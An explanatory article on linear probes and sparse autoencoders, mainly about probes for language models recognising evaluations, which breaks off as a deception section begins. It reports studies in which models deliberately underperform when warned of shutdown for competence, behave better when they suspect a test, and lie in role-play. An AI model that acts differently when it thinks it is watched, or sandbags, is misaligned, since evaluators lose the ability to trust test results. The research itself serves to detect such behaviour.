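# Linear probes and sparse autoencoders: finding directions for planning, theory of mind and safety-relevant behaviour in language models

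## How probes and sparse autoencoders find a direction

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are two methods for finding patterns of activity inside a language model that go with some property of the text or the model's behaviour, such as a statement being false or the model being about to refuse a request. Both belong to interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, and both represent a pattern as a direction in the space of the model's internal states. To train a probe, a researcher supplies examples labelled with the property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of candidate directions from unlabelled text, and the researcher then works out what each one responds to. Much of the interest in these methods comes from AI safety, because a direction that tracked deception could help detect it even when the model's written output looked innocent. It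 is harder to tell whether a given direction tracks deception or only something that accompanied deception in the examples, and many disputes about these methods are about this question.

### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. It turns every token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (80 of them in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B). In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, a layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information from one token to another, so that the vector at "she" can come to include whom the word refers to. Its MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron, then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on.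 In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, with $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. The stream's vector at one token and one layer is called an activation.

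Single entries of an activation, or neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a model fits more properties into an activation than the activation has entries by giving the properties nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues still consider this a hypothesis, because neurons with mixed responses can also arise in networks that have more entries than they need.

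A direction is a fixed vector $v$ with as many entries as the activation $h$. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives the dot product $v \cdot h$, which measures how far the activation extends along $v$. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a property can have a direction for which this number measures how strongly the property is present, and adding a multiple of $v$ to the activation shifts the model's behaviour to match. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) separates a weak version of the hypothesis, that some properties work this way, from a strong version, that all do. The success of probes and SAEs supports the weak version, but the strong version is false for at least some models.

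They also note that researchers have refuted an assumption once built into the hypothesis, that every feature is one-dimensional. The months of the year, for example, repeat in a cycle, so a loop represents them better than a line, and any single direction through the loop will confuse some months with others. A property could also have more than one direction, so finding one rarely justifies calling it the only one. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites a search that found more than 800 mutually perpendicular directions that each made a model write code.

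### The linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) fitted a separate classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks, without letting the classifiers influence the network. In one network, ResNet-50, the share of images the probes misclassified fell almost without interruption, from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last.

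A later layer cannot hold more information about the image than the layers before it, but a linear classifier can extract that information more easily as depth increases. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible the information is, and a poor score does not prove that it is missing. A good score also needs careful interpretation, because a probe would achieve some of it on an untrained network. On a small digit-recognition network, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights already reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

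In a language model, the procedure starts with labelled prompts, often contrast pairs that differ only in the property being studied. Nguyen and colleagues wanted a direction in Llama-3.3-70B that distinguishes tests from real use. One of their pairs used a multiple-choice question about whether the model was aware of being evaluated, with "yes" as the answer in one prompt and "no" in the other. They balanced the answer letters A and B across each dataset because a probe could otherwise have learned the letter instead of the property.

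Researchers next choose which token and layer to take activations from. Every prompt produces an activation at each token and layer, and the property may be easier to find in some of these than in others. They commonly use the last token of the prompt, the token of the answer, or an average over all tokens, and they usually try many layers and keep the best.

Then the researcher fits the direction, in one of two usual ways. Logistic regression models the probability of the label as

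$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and adjusts the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ until the probabilities agree with the labels as well as they can. The difference of means involves no such fitting:

$$w = \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{property present}) - \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{property absent})$$

Logistic regression gives weight to any feature that helps separate the labels, however small, while the difference of means includes any feature that differs on average between the two groups, relevant or not. Neither method can distinguish the property from features that correlate with it.

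The last step is to score the probe, which has to be done on prompts that weren't used to fit it. With several thousand numbers per activation and only a few hundred prompts, some direction will nearly always separate the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher value than a random negative one. Suppose three positive prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The positive prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

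Nguyen and colleagues built 480 probes by taking the difference of means on six training sets at all 80 layers, and kept the layer with the highest AUROC for each set. The probe they went on to use, from layer 23, scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction at the same layer and 0.584 for prompt length, which requires no access to the model. These comparisons support the result more strongly than the 0.816 alone. However, they used the same prompts to choose the layer and to calculate the reported score, which can only inflate it.

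### What a high score may owe to the probe

If a probe predicts with 97% accuracy whether each word of a sentence is a noun, a verb or something else, it may have found grammatical information in the activations, or it may have identified each word and memorised its label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the simplest case, a probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever the word is "walk", regardless of the word's role in the sentence.

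In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can do by memorisation. They tested probes on part-of-speech tagging, using ELMo, an early language model, and a standard set of 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. Because the tags were random, a probe could do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

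| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes were too close in accuracy on the real task to choose between them. But the large non-linear probe learned an arbitrary list almost as well as it learned grammar, so its 97.3 accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe learned the list less well, though its accuracy there was still 71.2. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 to 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4), perhaps because the identity of the word is easier to recover from the first layer.

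*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for a random-tag task is pure memorisation, which makes the task a poor stand-in for language. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the random rule always gives it the same tag. Belinkov raises a limitation that matters more here. Random tags suit properties of single words, and it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a whole sentence, while the labels in safety research ("deceptive", "harmful", "a test") nearly always belong to whole prompts.

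A control should still offer the probe exactly the shortcut one suspects it of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this principle to probes that predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these shuffled controls by an average of 0.284 in AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so position alone does not explain their success.

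When a probe on whole prompts is suspected of using a shortcut, the shortcut is usually a surface cue, such as a word, template or format that appears alongside the behaviour in the data. If every deceptive example is a role-play and every honest one is a plain question, a direction for role-play will look like a direction for deception.

### The sparse autoencoder

A probe can only find a property for which somebody has thought to write examples. The SAE came out of the wish to learn the model's own inventory of directions first and ask what they mean later. It is a small, separate neural network whose task is to rebuild an activation $x$ out of a few entries from a large dictionary. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

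$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are what the SAE learns. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone. The list $f$ is much longer than $x$, often by a factor of 4 to 16, and should contain mostly zeros. Writing $d_j$ for the $j$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, one can put the second equation as

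$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j f_j\,d_j$$

which shows where the directions come from. Each entry of the dictionary is an SAE feature (some papers say "latent"). It has a direction $d_j$, which stays fixed after training, and an activation $f_j$, which changes from token to token.

Training runs over the activations that a large body of text produces in the model, and minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

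The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. Designers also usually fix the length of each $d_j$ at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_j$ and lengthening every $d_j$ to compensate, without switching any features off.

This penalty is meant to limit the number of active features, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so the formula adds up the sizes of their activations instead. This shrinks every activation, even where the feature is clearly present. Two common variants avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest entries of $f$ and sets the rest to zero, with K commonly between 32 and 150. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU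 has given the most faithful reconstructions for a given number of active features, but that such gains do not reliably improve results on practical tasks. Researchers often do not choose the variant themselves, because many studies use ready-made dictionaries such as Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma models (JumpReLU) and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B (TopK).

An SAE's dictionary captures only part of what the model represents. Sharkey and colleagues report that replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features worsened its predictions to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Much of the missing part can be predicted from the activation itself, so it is not just noise. A property could therefore be present in the model but absent from the dictionary.

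The features a sparse autoencoder does find may be unreliable detectors. In one known fault, called absorption, a feature for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" because a narrower feature for that word alone has taken over part of its direction. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss those cases without warning. Larger dictionaries also split broad features into narrow ones, which may help or may only yield detectors for particular words. The sparsity penalty favours some kinds of pattern over others, and two training runs on the same data can produce noticeably different dictionaries.

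A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but instead of rebuilding an activation from itself, it uses a sparse list of features to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. Its features therefore describe a step of computation rather than the model's state at one point. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature found at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers, which lets researchers trace how features influence one another on a given prompt. Cross-layer transcoders only roughly approximate the original model. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers used them to replace all the MLP blocks in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

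### From a dictionary entry to a named feature

After training, a feature has a number and a direction but no label. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) describe the common way to label it, which is to collect the texts on which the feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. This takes little enough compute to run on a whole dictionary. The labels read well, but that is weak evidence that they are correct, because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, one can also find a plausible theme in the top texts of an arbitrarily chosen direction. A better check is to test whether a person or a model who knows only the label can predict which new texts will activate the feature.

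To find features for a particular behaviour, researchers usually use contrastive selection rather than going through all the labels. They run two sets of prompts through the model, one with the behaviour and one without, and keep the features whose activations differ most. The choice of the second set matters a great deal, as *LangFIR* shows. Wong and colleagues wanted features specific to one language in Llama-3.1-8B. They listed the features active in every one of a hundred sentences in a language such as Portuguese. Most of these had nothing to do with the language, and many seemed to respond to punctuation or spacing. So they also ran a hundred strings of random tokens of similar length and discarded every feature active in all of those too. This eliminated nearly the whole list, typically leaving fewer than five features per language. Removing the top two made the model worse at predicting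 text in that language but hardly affected the others. English was the exception, since removing its features changed almost nothing.

Without the random strings, the same procedure would have selected punctuation detectors as features of Portuguese. Contrastive selection has the same weakness as the difference of means. It finds what differs between two sets of prompts, so the researcher has to make sure the sets differ in only one way.

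### Testing a direction

The first test scores the direction on held-out prompts from the same prompt domain, meaning they share the topic, format, scenario, language and style of the prompts used to find it. A good score rules out overfitting to the training prompts, but the direction may still track a surface cue, because the held-out prompts contain that cue too.

Transfer, meaning how well a direction found in one domain works in another, is a more demanding test. If a direction found on role-played lies also picks out lies in business emails, it can't be relying on a cue peculiar to role-play, although it could still be relying on a cue that both domains share. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because the direction may have tracked a cue all along, the model may represent the property differently in the new domain, or the label may mean something slightly different there.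 A direction can also fail in practice despite a high AUROC in the new domain, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank within that domain. If all the scores shift upwards by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but an alarm with a fixed threshold could go off on every prompt.

Neither test shows that the model *uses* the direction. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the activations. To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene while the model runs.

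Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation,

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$$

and looks for a change in the output. With an SAE one can instead raise the entry $f_j$, decode, and put the result back into the model. If the behaviour follows, then the direction has a causal influence on it, which no probe score can establish. It does not follow that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour by this route. The added vector may move several features at once, or work through a pathway that the model would not otherwise take, and with a large $\alpha$ the activation may resemble nothing that real text produces. A fair test therefore also steers with random directions or unrelated features of the same strength.

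Ablation does the opposite and removes the direction. With $\hat{d}$ for the direction scaled to length one,

$$x \rightarrow x - \hat{d}\,(\hat{d} \cdot x)$$

takes away whatever the activation had along it. If the behaviour suffers and other behaviour does not, as with the Portuguese features, the direction contributed something specific. A null result proves less than one might think, because models often hold the same information in several places, and a spare copy may take over.

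Activation patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another prompt. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, one prompt asks for the capital of Italy and the other for the capital of France. If inserting an activation from the Italian prompt changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The inserted vector comes from a real run, so patching is less artificial than steering. Patching only the part of an activation that lies along a probe's direction tests the direction itself. But patching can reveal only what differs between the prompts. In the example, both answers are cities, so patching would not reveal what makes the model name a city.

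### Where the data enters

Every direction depends on texts that somebody chose. For a probe, these are the labelled prompts, which determine the direction and usually the layer and threshold too. An SAE depends on such choices at three points, and some are easy to overlook because its training needs no labels.

The training text determines which patterns occur often enough to be included in the dictionary. When Hussein and colleagues mapped 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, they found that many concerned programming, which they attributed to the training data. The texts used to label a direction also affect the meaning it is given. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of BERT, an early language model, in which human annotators gave the same direction dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the example texts came from. Each meaning was presumably a fair description of the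 texts the annotators saw.

An SAE may learn its dictionary without using any human definition of deception. But if a researcher then picks the "deception features" by comparing deceptive prompts with honest ones, any surface cue that separates the two sets can affect which features are chosen. A probe trained on contrasted prompts has the same problem.

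## Recognising a test: when a probe reads the format of the prompt

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, which developers call deployment. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, or hides abilities that might delay its release, test results will be a poor guide to how it behaves afterwards. Asking a model whether it is being tested is inconclusive, because the question itself suggests a test. A direction inside the model that tracked this recognition would remove the need to ask. But test prompts also differ from real requests in format. Benchmarks, the standard collections of test questions, are full of lettered options and tidy word problems, while people write to chatbots in loose prose. A probe trained to separate the two may therefore learn only to detect formats such as multiple choice.

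### Probes for test prompts in Llama-3.3-70B

The six probes that Nguyen and colleagues selected came from five datasets, four of which concerned tests. One contained the direct questions about being evaluated described earlier. In another, the model saw a prompt and had to say whether it came from testing or deployment. In a third, the model saw a textbook puzzle about people's beliefs and a real user's request, and had to say which came from a test. In a fourth, the model was told to pick one answer under test and another in deployment. The fifth contained only factual statements to mark as true or false.

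They scored all six probes on prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment" from one part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances. The AUROCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. The highest came from a probe trained on prompts from the same part of the dataset, and the direct question gave the 0.816 mentioned earlier. The probe trained on true-or-false statements scored 0.795, although none of those statements were about tests. A direction can evidently do well on this dataset even when the data used to build it has nothing to do with evaluation.

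Nguyen and colleagues used two baselines, prompt length and a count of special characters. The special-character count scored 0.598, and they concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features and not spurious correlations. But these baselines rule out only length and special characters as cues. Among the prompts with the most extreme scores, they found that the test-like ones often had more structure or formatting, and that the probe misclassified real requests that resembled questions from a maths benchmark.

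They then applied the direct-question probe to four sets of prompts used to study deception. It classified 37% of one set as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% of the other three. If the probe tracks recognition, the model represents most of these tests as artificial. But the tests are also scripted scenarios, some long and heavily formatted, so a probe that tracks format could produce similar percentages.

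To see whether the model uses the direction, Nguyen and colleagues gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It normally answered 58.6% correctly. When the system prompt warned the model that it was being evaluated and would be shut down if it was too competent, accuracy fell to 15.6%. Steering with the probe directions restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence telling the model it was now in deployment restored 83%. The best of 15 SAE features restored 25%.

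Restoring a quarter of the 43-point gap brings the model's accuracy to about 26%, roughly what random guessing achieves with four options, so the steering may only have disrupted the deliberate choice of wrong answers. A feature labelled as Japanese emoticons, included as an unrelated control, restored nearly as much (about 22%). Nguyen and colleagues call the SAE results ambiguous and suspect that the model does not use the probed representation to underperform on these questions.

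### Crossing format with context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's format from whether the prompt is a test, two things that ordinary training data combine. The probes were logistic regressions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activation at the prompt's last token. For the standard probe, Devbunova took 1,076 questions from three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). The deployment examples were an equal number of opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The benchmark questions were originally longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova sampled the messages to match the questions' distribution of lengths.

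Devbunova added two sets of prompts to separate context from format. For the first, DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrote ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, with instructions to keep the task the same and not to mention evaluation. The second set contains tests in free-form language, taken from the first turn of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning. Devbunova then trained a second probe, the paired probe, on all four sets, holding out a fifth of the data for testing. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation, using activations from layer 24.

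| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual first turns | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT, rewritten | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts by format whenever format and context disagreed. Its false positive rate on the rewritten requests was above 94% at every layer reported, from 8 to 31. The probe classified almost none of the ShareGPT messages as evaluation after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone without changing their structure, so formal language does not explain the errors. Devbunova also found that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in answers in some rewrites. Removing these raised the false positive rate from between 55% and 70% to about 94%, so the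 leaked answers had hidden part of the effect.

### A toy example

A small calculation shows how a probe can be nearly perfect on its training data and wrong on every prompt that separates format from context. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular directions of length one. Let $c$ be +1 for a test and −1 for deployment, let $f$ be +1 for benchmark format and −1 for free-form text, and suppose that the model's activation is

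$$h = c\,u + 3f\,v$$

The model represents both properties, but format three times as strongly. In the standard training data every test has benchmark format and every deployment prompt is free-form, so $f = c$. The mean activation is $u + 3v$ for tests and $-u - 3v$ for deployment, and the difference of means points along $u + 3v$. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights gives the same direction, because all the training activations lie on that one line. The probe's score for a new prompt is

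$$(u + 3v)\cdot h = c + 9f$$

Format counts nine times as much as context in the score because the factor of 3 appears in both the activation and the direction. On prompts like the training data, where $f = c$, the score is $10c$, which always has the right sign. Where $f = -c$, the score is $c(1 - 9) = -8c$, so every answer is wrong. The probe classifies a rewritten ShareGPT request ($c = -1$, $f = +1$) as a test, with a score of +8, and a MuTual line ($c = +1$, $f = -1$) as deployment, with a score of −8.

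If half the tests and half the deployment prompts have benchmark format, the format terms cancel within each mean, leaving $u$ and $-u$. The probe's direction is then $u$, its score is $c$, and every answer is right. The activations were the same in both cases, so the first probe's failure does not mean that the model lacked a representation of context. Devbunova gives the same caution about the real result. Not every confound does this much damage. With $0.5f$ in place of $3f$, the probe trained on confounded data would score $c + 0.25f$ and always get the sign right.

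### What the paired probe learned

Paired training cut the false positives from 94.5% to 7.2%, as the calculation predicts if the model represents context. But the held-out prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. First turns from MuTual are lines of conversation between two people, and they are shorter than ShareGPT messages, which ask an assistant for something. In the benchmark format, one language model wrote all the deployment prompts and none of the tests.

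Results on safety benchmarks support this suspicion. Devbunova ran both probes on 520 prompts from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. This is unsurprising for the standard probe, since most of the requests are plain instructions without answer options. But a probe that had learned what tests have in common should have flagged at least some of these prompts, which exist only for testing. Alternatively, the model may not represent these prompts as tests, since a short harmful request could well come from a real user.

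The labels are therefore ambiguous. "Deployment" on a rewritten ShareGPT request records where the text came from, which the model cannot see. Four lettered options are good evidence of a test, so a model could reasonably infer that it was being tested. The 94.5% shows that the probe follows format, but not whether the model treats format as a sign of testing.

There is some evidence that small models recognise tests by their format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or deployment and to explain their answers. In the models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking content made up over 90% of the stated reasons. In the larger ones, the share fell to about 60%, and reasoning about the prompt's purpose or recalling a known benchmark rose to about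 35%. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but replacing test-like wording also changed the verdict from test to deployment for 48% of 200 prompts on average, compared with 27% for steering alone and about 70% for both together. For such models, a probe that reads format may be using similar cues to the model itself, but it would still be a poor monitor for a realistic test without that format.

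### Directions from matched pairs

Instead of balancing format across datasets, researchers can build the direction from pairs of prompts that contain the same task and differ only in framing. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this with 16 pairs from an earlier study, using framings such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They computed the direction as the difference in mean activations at the last token, in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

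None of the pairs came from the four datasets they used next. The deployment prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They set a decision threshold using WildChat, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They calculated the AUROCs from 100 WildChat prompts and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, resampled ten times. The direction's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5. A direction built without any benchmark questions could therefore still distinguish benchmark prompts from real conversations, which we would not expect from the format study alone.

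How much this counts against the format explanation depends on the test data. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the matched pairs make surface features unlikely to dominate the direction. However, when the format signal is strong, even a slight tilt towards format is enough for format to dominate the score. In the toy example, the direction $u + 0.4v$ gives a score of $c + 1.2f$, so format outweighs context.

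The results also varied in ways one would not expect from a stable representation of being tested. The AUROC fell below chance at several layers, especially in the two Olmo models. In Nemotron3-49B it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in the rest. Averaging that model's scores over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers, so the direction separated the prompts but ranked them backwards. The threshold came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, so whether a high score indicated a test depended on which benchmark the test came from.

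Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe's scores with what the models wrote. Another language model graded 3,000 responses from each model, from 0 to 3, for signs that the model thought it was being evaluated. At least 93.9% of each model's responses received a zero, and the correlation between grades and probe scores stayed below 0.19, close to what random directions produced. Steering towards the evaluation side of the direction raised the average grade by about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points in three models. In a fourth, the effect was irregular and many outputs were empty. Steering can therefore make a model talk about being tested, even though the probe's score hardly predicts when the model will do so without steering.

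A probe can depend on the prompt's format even when steering with its direction works. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a probe for a web-browsing agent's tendency to select page elements that do not exist. Steering with the probe's direction reduced these errors by up to 85%, but both the probe and the steering worked much less well when the researchers changed the list of available actions from JSON to a numbered list.

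### Rewriting prompts to raise a probe's score

If a probe detects what makes a prompt look like a test, one could use it to write more realistic tests. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, using the probe that Nguyen and colleagues had trained on direct questions. They took 371 role-play scenarios that invite a model to lie and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven versions of each. They then kept the version the probe scored as most like deployment, or the original if no version scored higher. The share of prompts above the deployment threshold rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, compared with 15.1% when they perturbed sentences at random.

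They then gave both versions to six models. The share of deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better under test.

It is doubtful that recognition of a test caused the change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told to remove labels, bullets, headings and quotation marks and to write a single conversational paragraph, so the formatting alone could have raised the probe's score. The rewriting also changed the model's task. One original prompt casts the model as an employee who wants to spread rumours about a rival, and a colleague asks it a question. In the rewrite, a user describes the rivalry and asks for advice on what to say. Xiong and colleagues checked by hand whether each rewrite preserved the original intent, but a model that plays a liar in fiction may well refuse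 to advise a user on how to lie.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The investigation in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* started from a change in the model's behaviour during training, rather than from a contrast between benchmarks and chats. The model had become more likely to remark that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved when it made such a remark. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model also recognised tests without mentioning them, and whether this explained some of its good behaviour.

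The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, with the final version. They looked for the features whose average activation had increased most on the same test scenarios. Both versions received identical prompts, so a difference in format between two prompt sets could not explain the result. On a set of invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the feature that increased most was one they labelled "fake or suspicious content". Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also increased on tests of this kind. So did features for structured documents and for the colons in JSON, which shows that the model's response to formatting had also changed. The researchers chose the four content features for further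 study because their labels seemed relevant.

To test for a causal role, they steered against these four features, six other SAE features and four directions that each came from a single pair of prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". In 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, the unmodified model mentioned a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Steering against any of the 14 directions reduced the mentions, and steering against some of them raised misbehaviour, to at most 8 or 9%. Steering along ten random SAE features reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour. In a set of scenarios about sabotaging research, the effect amounted to one or a few cases in 50, and in a set about financial crime there was none.

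The steering results are better evidence that a model uses such directions than any of the classification scores, largely because of the random-feature control. It is less certain what the directions represent. Anthropic could not rule out that they combine recognition of a test with something about good conduct, and it suggests that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning in one example. The label "fake or suspicious content" is also consistent with a simpler explanation. Steering may have made the model less alert to suspicious material, and so more likely to comply with harmful instructions, the most common failure under steering, whether or not it had any notion of a test.

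Anthropic also tested whether the four features predicted behaviour without steering, using 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted whether behaviour was good or bad only slightly better than chance, so they explain little of the natural variation in behaviour. For a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

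### What paired prompts hold constant

Balancing removes only the cues that the researcher has balanced, and a probe can still learn the others. We can show this by adding a third term, $2g\,w$, to the toy example, where $w$ is perpendicular to $u$ and $v$ and $g$ stands for who wrote the prompt. If format is balanced but $g = c$ throughout the training data, the difference of means points along $u + 2w$ and the score is $c + 4g$. On prompts where $g = -c$, the score is $-3c$, so the probe is wrong every time.

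The writer is a realistic cue. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked language models directly, rather than using probes, whether transcripts came from evaluation or deployment. Earlier work had mixed deployment transcripts from several models without regard to which model had produced them. Li and colleagues had six models each judge transcripts from all six, and found that the model behind a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the judgements, when it should have explained none. The effect persisted after the judging model had rewritten up to nine of the final messages. In the format study, the writer likewise coincides with the context for every prompt in benchmark format.

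Measuring cues and subtracting them has a similar limit, because cues that nobody measured can remain. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) applies this method to a probe for whether a mathematical solution is correct. It removes the part of the activations that seven surface features, such as word and digit counts, can predict linearly. This correction can also introduce error in a new domain, where surface features may relate to activations differently.

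Pairs that share their text are better in one respect, because they hold every cue in that text constant, including cues nobody thought of. They still differ in the rest of their wording. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest deployment, and put identical tasks into all 36 combinations. Two directions from the same combination but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Directions from different combinations had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

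Changing only the deployment framing also moved the correlation between model size and probe score from +0.94 to −0.82 across four sizes of Qwen2.5, so a researcher could have reported that larger models are more aware of tests, or less aware, depending on one phrase. Noël scored these directions on the same part of the Situational Awareness Dataset that Nguyen and colleagues had used. Its tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions and its deployment prompts are real requests, so surface form alone largely separates the two. Directions built to carry no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial fraction of the published scores.

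Noël recommends using many framings. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all framings, and this shared part is a better candidate for the concept than any single direction. With one framing, the reliability of comparisons between models was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding test prompts without limit would raise it only to 0.021, but adding framings could raise it to 0.541.

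However, averaging cannot remove what all the framings share, and all the evaluation framings announce a test. The resulting direction may therefore track the announcement, whereas the safety concern is about a model that infers it is being tested without being told. The MASK prompts are closer to that situation, but their format and topic changed along with the context.

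## Deception: from role-played lies to insider trading and deliberate underperformance

A probe for deception would be most useful when the text doesn't reveal the lie, for example when a model denies having broken a rule and nobody can check. But as *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out, researchers lack examples of highly capable models lying strategically about their own goals. Instead, they mostly train probes on lies they told the model to tell, often in role-play, and hope the direction also detects other lies.

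### The search for a truth direction

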